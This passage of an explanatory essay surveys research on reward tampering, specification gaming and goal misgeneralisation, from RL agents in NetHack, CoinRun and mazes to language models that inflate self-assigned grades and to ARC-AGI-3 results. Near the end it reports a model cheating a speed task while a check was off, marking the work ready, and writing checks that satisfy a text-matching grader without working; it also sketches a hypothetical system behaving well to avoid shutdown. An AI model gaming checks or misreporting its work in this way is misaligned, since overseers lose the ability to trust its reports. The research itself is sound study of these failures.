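*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. The agent might alter the program that calculates the reward, for example by exploiting a game bug that lets a player run arbitrary code. Or it might alter only the information that goes into that program, which is sensor tampering and is what the NetHack agent did.

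Not every change to the input counts as tampering. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and the designer expects that. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as

O = O(S; Θ)

where S stands for the facts that matter to the task and Θ for the way those facts produce a picture. The agent tampers if it pushes Θ outside the range that the designer intended. In NetHack, S includes where the Oracle is, and eating the mold changes Θ, because the game then draws the Oracle's symbol in places where there is no Oracle.

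Their own example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. A special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

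Everitt and colleagues treat sensor tampering as a kind of specification gaming. The Pokémon agents that fought endless battles to collect healing rewards were also gaming their reward, but their creatures really did recover health, so the measurement was correct. In the cases below, the measurement was wrong.

Dharna and colleagues describe two more examples. In one, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent in Minecraft, a building game, for obtaining certain items. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear in the inventory although the agent had not made it. The agent could not use the item but still received the reward. The researchers think this is the main reason the agent failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe. A version first trained on the opening minutes of human games, where players make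 their basic tools properly, did not learn to do this.

In the other example, a simulated robot hand got its reward from people watching video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Here, the people judging the clips were deceived. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem.

Tampering is less attractive when it also spoils the agent's own view. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that shares its observations with the reward program may need them to be accurate. When the NetHack agent hallucinates, it can no longer tell which monster is next to it, but this matters little if the monster can't move while the agent presses Enter.

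One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from earlier work by Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent's world model represents as true instead of on what the screen shows. If the model recorded that the character was hallucinating and that the Oracle was still several levels below, a false symbol would earn nothing. This works only if the agent is not deceived and the reward program can interpret the model correctly.

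### Language models that grade themselves

The simplest case is an agent that can set its own reward at any time. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove when manipulating a measurement earns more reward than doing the task. They assume that one action produces the maximum reward of 1 whatever the real situation, and that the agent can take it at every step. Doing the task earns at most r_task per step, which is less than 1.

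An agent that always manipulates collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). If it works on the task for one step and then always manipulates, it collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is always positive. With γ at 0.99 and r_task at 0.9, the agent would get 100 by manipulating throughout and at most 99.9 by working on the task first.

The proof is short because it makes strong assumptions, namely that manipulation carries no penalty, never fails and is always available. The result does not apply directly to the NetHack agent, which has to wait for a yellow mold, survive until then, and accept only one reward per game. For that agent, whether hallucinating is better than descending the dungeon depends on how likely each is to work and how long each takes.

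Africa and Ting then tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in a setting that does match the assumptions. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In one version of the training, the reward was the true score. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score. In a third, the model's own grade was the reward.

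For Llama's summaries, the self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on the true score. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect. So control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the other 0.55 occurs without it.

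The scoring method may account for some of that remainder. It counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. A model that gives such a summary 0.8 looks overconfident even if a reader would agree with the 0.8.

Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models are more likely to manipulate their reward when a task is ambiguous. But grades are capped at 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the true score. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right when it set its own reward, so its inflation there could be at most 0.25. Easy tasks would therefore show less inflation even if the model gave itself full marks every time.

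The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that training raises the grades models give their own work when those grades are the reward. Unlike the NetHack agent, the models did not have to discover a way to tamper with their reward, because Africa and Ting gave them direct control of it. Once a grade earns a reward, a model can learn to give itself full marks regardless of what it would otherwise have estimated. The grade then no longer reveals what the model expects its true score to be, so the high grades don't show that the models overrated their work.

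## When does a false association become a learned goal?

The NetHack agent could cheat because the program that checked for the Oracle was faulty. In case C the reward is correct, but the agent keeps seeking the flash that came with cleared levels in training, even in a new edition of the game where any explosion produces one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

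### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong belief

Specification gaming can look the same from the outside. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites the example of a boat-racing agent whose designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

The boat scored well on the reward as written, but the ship in case C scores badly because it clears no levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces this difference to the feedback in training. In specification gaming the feedback was wrong, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it was right but fitted more than one goal.

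An agent may score low because it has a wrong goal or because it has a false belief. We can tell which by asking what it would do once it learned the truth. Imagine two agents in the new edition that both blow up their ships at every opportunity. The first wants cleared levels, which it values at 1 each, and wrongly believes that an explosion clears the level with probability 0.9. The second wants flashes, which it also values at 1 each, and correctly believes that an explosion always produces one. Both value flying on at 0.3.

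Both agents now learn that explosions never clear a level. For the agent whose goal is to clear levels, the value of exploding falls from 0.9 to 0, so it keeps flying. For the agent whose goal is flashes, the value stays at 1 because its goal doesn't depend on clearing levels.

| Fault | Reward as written | Prediction of what exploding does | After learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming (case A) | High | Correct | Keeps exploding |
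| False causal belief (case B) | Lower than it could be | Wrong | Stops exploding |
| Goal misgeneralisation (case C) | Low | Can be correct | Keeps exploding |

An agent can also have both a false belief and a faulty goal. If it wants flashes and wrongly believes that explosions cause them, correcting the belief will stop the explosions, but the agent will then look for another way to get a flash. An observer therefore has to keep watching after the correction to detect the faulty goal.

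### One number for means and ends

This test assumes that an agent keeps its beliefs separate from its goals. An agent with a world model may do so, but a value function has only one number for each situation. In the training for case C, a flash comes with a reward of 1 for clearing the level, so the value of reaching a flash settles at 1 if we ignore later rewards. The value would also be 1 if the designer had given that reward for the flash instead of the level. Since the number is only the reward the agent expects, we can't tell from it whether the flash is an end in itself or a sign of something else.

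Such an agent also can't be told that its association is false. It can only learn this from flashes that bring no reward. With α at 0.5, one such flash lowers the value from 1 to 0.5, and another lowers it to 0.25. This is less than the 0.3 that flying on would bring, so the agent stops exploding. An observer could describe this change in a single number either as correcting a belief about flashes or as no longer wanting them.

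If training has ended, the value stays at 1. For an agent built this way, a learned goal is a reward prediction that is no longer corrected.

Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation test agents whose training has ended. They can show that an agent competently pursues a proxy, something that correlated with the intended goal in training, but not whether the agent would keep pursuing it after learning that the proxy and the goal are different.

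### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning. The researchers used CoinRun, the platform game in which only reaching the coin brings a reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

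The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always in the same position. The error became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, though that was still 2,000 levels out of 100,000. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the work, put the reduction at about threefold.

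Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. When the training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to fetch coins from anywhere. They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. It earned nearly the same reward as with a visible one, which suggests that it had been getting coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced that agent somewhat.

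In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere, but they still relied on the location unless the region was quite large. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position over a fifth of the level had been enough, so the amount of variety an agent needs seems to depend on the game.

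In another maze, the agent learned to fetch a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fitted "fetch yellow things" and "fetch lines" equally well.

In the last of these games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it was distracted by the picture of its own keys in the top right corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to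 collect them. Of these cases, this one is the most like the ship's flash, because the agent was pursuing a part of the display that could not earn it any reward.

A commenter on the 2021 account suggested that the agent might have learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That order would be wasteful, but the agent might still open every chest. The suggestion doesn't explain why the agent spent some games chasing the picture of its keys.

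### Two parts of one agent, two proxies

All these agents had an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function that guides the actor's training. After training, the actor chooses each button without using the critic, so its choices can conflict with the critic's value estimates.

Langosco and colleagues compared the goals of the actor and the critic in CoinRun. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

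The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. This makes it harder to say what goal the agent has learned, because its value function, the obvious place to look, wrongly predicts what it will do. Correcting the critic's estimates after training would not change how the agent plays.

The critic's lack of response to the coin is surprising, because a background shape that looked like a coin raised the value estimate in the 2020 CoinRun study described earlier. jbkjr and Langosco applied that study's tools to levels with the coin out of place and found that the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the 2020 study, replied that these levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one the agent had trained on. The coin's position was not the only change, so the unfamiliar graphics may explain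 some of the difference.

### Following a bad leader

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes got no sign of their mistake during a game, but Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did. In a three-dimensional world, this agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every game. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. A second player, the expert, visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes dropped out partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order, and it usually made no mistakes.

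The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Unlike the agents in CoinRun and the mazes, this agent was not built to show the error.

The agent could observe the rewards and penalties it had just received and remember events within a game, so it had the information it needed to stop following the leader, but it kept following. This is the best evidence from these experiments that an agent can keep pursuing a proxy when the facts against it are available. However, the expert had always been right in training, so the agent presumably had little chance to learn that a series of penalties means a bad leader. It may have failed to infer that the leader was bad, which would be a failure of belief. To show that the goal itself was wrong,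 the researchers would need evidence that the agent expected the next penalty and followed anyway.

Another of their experiments tested an agent that never stops learning. The agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

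More experience therefore corrected the goal only where the agent could still undo the damage. The goal should be easy to correct when a ship restarts after every explosion, as long as the agent is still learning.

### When the reward itself rewards the means

The agent that hoarded keys treated a means as an end, although its reward was correct. Marklund and colleagues show that the same error can occur in the reward function itself, and that even slightly confusing means with ends there can be disastrous.

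The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives it a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on reaches the goal about once in 100 steps and earns 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state M/20, or 5, because that state leads to the goal:

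| Way of playing | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained on the mistaken reward will stay in the intermediate state, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, leads to this result in their example if M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect a similar problem wherever an agent can't reach the goal often but can easily stay at, or return to, a state on the way to it.

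Reward functions can pick up this confusion from people. A common method fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short clips of play, as Motif did with Llama 2's choices between messages. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. But people may also look at where the clip ends, in which case they are judging

(rewards within the clip) + V(final state)

Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the method fits the reward to enough comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The agent then gets reward for being in a promising position. With ε at 0.01, this traps an agent in the intermediate state whenever M is above about 1.01.

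They find the same pattern in a 2018 study in which agents learned Atari games from such reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it could collect the learned reward indefinitely, whereas it could complete the level only once. In Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

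The agent on the ladder did what its reward function rewarded, which is specification gaming. The agent with the keys had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal from it. The ship could go wrong in either way. If people judged clips of the game and preferred those that ended in a flash, the reward learned from their judgments would be higher for flashes, and the fault would lie in the reward, as in case A.

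### The argument step by step

These experiments illustrate a general argument about how an agent comes to pursue a proxy:

1. Training strengthens whatever tends to lead up to reward.
2. During training, some proxy goes together with the intended goal.
3. Learning may favour the proxy over the goal.
4. New conditions separate the two.
5. The agent's skills survive the change.

If all of this is true of an agent, it will skilfully pursue the proxy at the expense of the goal.

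Under the learning rules, training strengthens whatever leads up to reward. The effects of pure coincidences tend to cancel out over many games, unlike those of a proxy that comes with every reward.

An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the goal perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can pursue the proxy and still come close to the highest possible reward, if situations that separate the proxy from the goal are rare enough in training. Suppose the coin is out of place in 2% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin will miss it in at most 2% of levels and, if it makes no other mistakes, average at least 9.8 points out of 10. If training can end with any agent that averages at least 9.8, it may therefore end with this one. But it doesn't have to, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels removed much of the CoinRun agents'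 error.

It is much less certain when learning will favour the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect this when the proxy is simpler or more common than the goal, as keys are more common than chances to open a chest. But such rules don't yet predict much. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred colour to shape, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in 108 agents that had learned to fetch coloured shapes in mazes.

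Brown and Young also found that early goals persist. They trained most of their agents on one object and then, for three million more steps, on another. Features of the first object still attracted the agents, even when the second object didn't share them. If early goals also persist in other games, an agent first trained with a bonus for surprise might still seek flashes after its designer removed the bonus and rewarded only cleared levels.

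An agent can create new conditions within the same game by succeeding. In another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent earned points for apples and needed shields against monsters. Agents that trained in games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them, so they learned to favour shields. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they got fewer apples than agents trained on long games.

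An agent does not always keep its skills after the change. The leader-following agent got stuck in one place when the researchers turned its view upside down. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle also relied on a proxy, but they played no better than random when the opponent became invisible. Neither result is goal misgeneralisation, because the agents no longer pursued anything competently.

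The argument explains how the error can arise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

### Do these agents have goals?

In this context, "goal" usually describes behaviour, so even a network that turns pixels into button presses can learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent does well at some unintended task in the new conditions while remaining capable of the intended one. They count it as capable if it could do the intended task well after a little further training. Their definition doesn't require the agent to have a desire or an internal representation of the goal.

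Langosco and colleagues tried to make the idea more exact by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that responds to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. If the goal explanation fits better and the agent earns little reward, they call the result goal misgeneralisation.

They checked this definition on a grid. The goal-based explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for a mostly random path. But the researchers had generated these paths by simple rules, such as taking the shortest route to the old goal, so the check supports the definition but is not evidence about the agent in CoinRun. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the researchers' definition also never specifies how little reward counts as low.

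Brown and Young provide better evidence from trained agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They scored every object using the same kind of formula that Motif used to score messages. For pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often about 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training. This doesn't show that the agents represent a goal, because a network that simply steers more strongly towards some shapes than others could also produce this result.

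The word "goal" fits the maze agent better than the CoinRun agent that ran through the wall. The CoinRun agent may just have had a strong habit of pressing "right", but the maze agent had to find a new route to the corner in every maze, which no fixed sequence of presses could do.

### Is varied training a cheap cure?

These results could suggest that goal misgeneralisation is easy to fix. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the error in CoinRun, and the agents in the game with monsters behaved well once their training games lasted 100 steps. For the ship, adding some levels in which a flash comes without progress might be enough.

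Each of these remedies is easy to apply only if the designer already knows what the proxy is. The 100,000 levels of CoinRun did not help while the coin stayed in the same place, and a designer who had never thought about the flash would have no reason to vary it. Shah and colleagues note that any training leaves countless features of the world fixed, and that nobody can anticipate all the ones that will matter later. Even the right kind of variety can be too rare to rule out the proxy, as the theorem about rare situations shows.

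### Would a more capable agent get it right?

Shah and colleagues argue that this problem is not limited to simple agents, because a more capable agent could understand what its designer wanted and still pursue a different goal. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns to book restaurants for a user called Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it knows that she prefers video calls, but it still tries to persuade her to go to restaurants and misleads her about the risk of infection.

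They also imagine two very capable systems, one that has the goals its designers intended and another that has different goals but behaves well to avoid being shut down. Both behave perfectly in training, so even a flawless reward can't determine which of them training will produce.

This shows that a capable system can have the wrong goal, but not that it is likely to. The objection is also partly right. More capability should help when the problem is a failure to understand, and such a failure may be why the agent kept following the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues list larger models and more training data among the things that can make systems more robust. But if the goal is wrong, more skill makes the result worse. The agent did worse than random movement because it was good at following the anti-expert.

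### Do agents learn to seek reward itself?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against the idea that agents learn to pursue reward itself. In Turner's view, reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and the agent need not represent reward at all. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to seek it out, so the agent comes to care about rubbish. By the same reasoning, the ship's agent would care about cleared levels or flashes rather than the reward it receives for them.

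*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online discussion, gives the counterexample of a game in which the correct choice switches from time to time. Ordinary training can produce a network that changes its choice after, say, five failures in a row, because that many failures make a switch likely. The training rule doesn't represent reward or the game, but the network it produces may compute which choice will bring the most reward. Seth Herd goes further in the same discussion and expects the systems that matter most for safety to aim at maximum reward.

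The agent that followed the anti-expert fits Turner's view better. It could observe its own reward, as a reward-seeker would need to, but it kept following the anti-expert as the penalties added up. Training can therefore produce a reward-seeker, as the counterexample shows, but it doesn't always do so.

In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner defends the original thesis but considers reward-seeking more likely than before. One reason is that language models, unlike game-playing agents trained from scratch, already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. A commenter on the essay takes a middle position, arguing that some language models want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

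The newest evidence also comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its work, and measured whether its behaviour changed too. When a late version of a model from an OpenAI training run had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke a promise 87% of the time in order to finish. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

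This resembles the test with the two ships because the researchers changed a belief and observed what the model did next. If the late version had only learned the goal of finishing tasks, its belief about the grader should have mattered little. But the result doesn't show that the model pursued reward for its own sake, since it may have pursued the grader's approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

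Højmark and colleagues warn that varied training may not remove this proxy. A designer can add levels in which the ship gets a flash without making progress. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward on every task the grader scores, so adding more tasks won't correct it.

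## Do language-model agents form false beliefs about games and about how they are scored?

Language-model agents form false beliefs about games, and researchers can often read those beliefs because the agents write their theories down. Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agents receive no intrinsic reward, and their networks don't change during play. Researchers can therefore use the games to test whether an agent misunderstands what its actions do, but not whether an intrinsic reward for surprise misfires.

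### Games that explain nothing

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The games are turn-based, and the player has some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to work out what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, while later levels combine several rules. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

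The score measures efficiency. If people need h actions for a level and the model takes a actions, it scores (h/a)², so a model that takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first level is worth 1/21 of the total, just under 5%.

In official tests, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical person, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. A model with a total score below 1% must have left most levels unfinished, rather than just finishing them slowly. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

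### What 160 replays showed

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from spring 2026, along with the models' reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%. The reviewers wrote down the right strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model saw what a button did but didn't understand what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and pours paint from it to copy a picture. By step 4, Opus knew that one button turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen that another poured the paint. It never connected these facts, so its belief was incomplete rather than false.

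Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted actions on moves suited to Breakout. In the remaining kind of failure, a model finished a level without understanding how. ARC Prize doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

### Winning with the wrong theory

The clearest false belief arose in ka59, a game with two characters and two target outlines. Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the character it controlled. The player can switch between the characters, so the click probably gave Opus control of the other one, which could look like a jump. The mistake didn't matter on the first level, but the second required the player to push things and match shapes. Opus instead settled on a firmer version of its theory, "click each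 target to fill it", and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

Opus expected an action to have an effect it did not have, which is the error of case B. The agent that waited in a corner in Invest may have made the same kind of error, but Opus stated its expectation.

A win can strengthen a wrong theory even if the player weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose Opus gives the teleport theory a 20% chance. It expects to win the level with probability 0.8 if the theory is right, and 0.1 otherwise. After the win, the theory's probability rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The win was just as likely under the correct theory, but Opus can raise that theory's probability only if it has considered it. If Opus had also given the correct theory a 20% chance at the start, both theories would have risen to 42%. Opus might have been able to tell which was right by clicking deliberately while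 watching both characters, though this would have used an action.

In another game, cn04, Opus was wrong about what counted as success. By step 23 it had found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the aim. By step 60 it was also treating the top row of the screen as a progress display and clicking around to advance it. ARC Prize calls this progress fake, and Opus scored zero.

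Opus took the top row as a sign that it was winning, as the agent in case C did with the ship's flash. In case C, the flash had come with real progress in training, but Opus had never played this game, so it presumably got the idea from other games, many of which show progress along the top of the screen.

GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake. In ka59 it correctly identified the two targets and the second character but never committed to a plan. In another game it noticed that movements were mirrored, but then turned to comparisons with Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This contrast with Opus is uncertain because GPT-5.5's official runs did not include its reasoning. ARC Prize took the reasoning from separate runs that encouraged the model to describe its interpretations, which may have led it to produce more of them.

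### From under 1% to 100%

Later models did far better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports the best verified score in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports those from December.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
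| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The two set-ups differ in what the model remembers. The standard set-up carries over only the model's written replies from turn to turn, while the other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different set-ups. A fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

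Preserving Astra's reasoning affected its score more than changing its reasoning effort did. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Under the standard set-up, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. Perhaps without hidden reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into its replies, which it could still read later.

Some of the failures in the spring replays may therefore have been failures of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol playing cd82, the paint game, with its reasoning preserved. The model solved all six levels, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A model that loses its reasoning each turn may have trouble connecting two buttons that it tried several turns apart. It may also keep a theory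 but lose any doubts it had about that theory, although nobody appears to have tested this on the ka59 error.

At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median human who finished them, and about half as many on average. Such efficient play suggests that Astra acted on few wrong theories, especially on later levels that depend on several rules at once. But the score doesn't measure beliefs directly, and ARC Prize has not published a list of Astra's errors like the one for the spring models.

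False beliefs are also easier to correct in these games than they would be in the ship's game. The rules are deterministic, so if a move doesn't have the predicted effect, the player knows at once that something in its theory is wrong. When flashes come at random, as in the earlier example of coincidence, one explosion without a flash would not refute the belief that explosions make flashes more likely, and even 20 explosions might not be enough to tell whether it is true. We can therefore learn little from Astra's results about how well it would handle chance or a hidden common cause.

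### Does it help to write the theory as a program?

In one test, ARC Prize gave Astra tools for writing and running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find a route, to fight, and to predict patrols, as well as one to compare its predictions with what happened. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) calls a program that contains the agent's current theory of the game an executable world model. The agent can run it to test a plan without using any actions in the game.

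Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of this approach matter. Four versions of the same coding agent played the 25 public games:

- The textual version kept its theory in words, though it could still write small programs.
- The executable version also had to keep its theory as a program.
- The simplification version was the same, with repeated requests to replace special cases by general rules.
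- The verification version added a fixed format and an exact replay check, in which the program had to reproduce every recorded screen from the actions taken so far.

With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the verification version scored highest, sometimes narrowly, at both levels of effort Rodionov tried, but it used far more computing resources. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the plain executable one at both levels of effort, so writing the theory as a program was not enough by itself to improve the score. A more capable model or more effort often made more difference than the choice of version.

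The newer GPT-5.6 Sol needed the checks even less. At maximum effort, the textual version finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version still scored higher, and it also finished every level at the next lower effort setting.

Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against past play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% under the standard set-up. Writing the rules as a program can't fully explain the gain, because Rodionov's textual version also finished every level. Much of the gain probably comes from working as a coding agent with files and a continuous conversation.

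In Rodionov's tests, each version played each game only once per setting, so some of the narrow differences may be luck. The verification version changed several things together, so its results can't be attributed to the replay check alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games and could have learned about them in training.

The ka59 game suggests how a replay check could expose a false belief. If a click switches control between two characters but the agent's program teleports one of them instead, the replay will show an empty cell where the recorded screen still shows a character. The agent can then detect that its theory is wrong, even though it won the level.

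A match proves much less, because it shows only that the program fits what the agent has already seen, as Rodionov points out. Suppose the screen has flashed three times, each time when the ship exploded, and the ship has never exploded without a flash. A program with the rule "an explosion causes a flash" reproduces this record perfectly, even if a timer caused all three flashes.

Agents can also record which theories they have rejected. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a December 2026 competition entry whose agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and keep files of confirmed and ruled-out rules. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together, so it doesn't show how much these files helped.

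### Beliefs about the grader

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to guess what the game rewards, and a model doing ordinary work may also guess how someone will grade it. Like Højmark and colleagues, another group tested this in 2026 by changing models' beliefs about their graders. These models did programming tasks instead of playing games, and they did not control their grades, unlike the models that graded themselves.

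In one task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The model was supposed to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic check that normally tested this was temporarily off, and the model had that information. In 2 of 77 runs, it met the time limit by spoiling the charts, noted that the check would not catch this, and marked the work as ready.

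The researchers returned to a point just before the decision in one of these runs and let the model continue from there many times. When they changed the model's belief by adding a message that the check was back on, the cheating stopped. A message that the check was still off had little effect, so a reminder of the check can't explain the change.

The model also distinguished between graders. In another task, it had to write a check that would search a whole project for errors and block any new version until they were fixed. The project contained 258 errors, and in 69 of 100 runs the model left them in place, usually by writing a check that ignored most of the files. It took such shortcuts less often when the prompt mentioned a grader, and less often still when that grader was a senior engineer rather than a simple text-matching script. When the prompt mentioned the script, the model often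 guessed which text the script would look for, then wrote a check that contained the text but did not always run.

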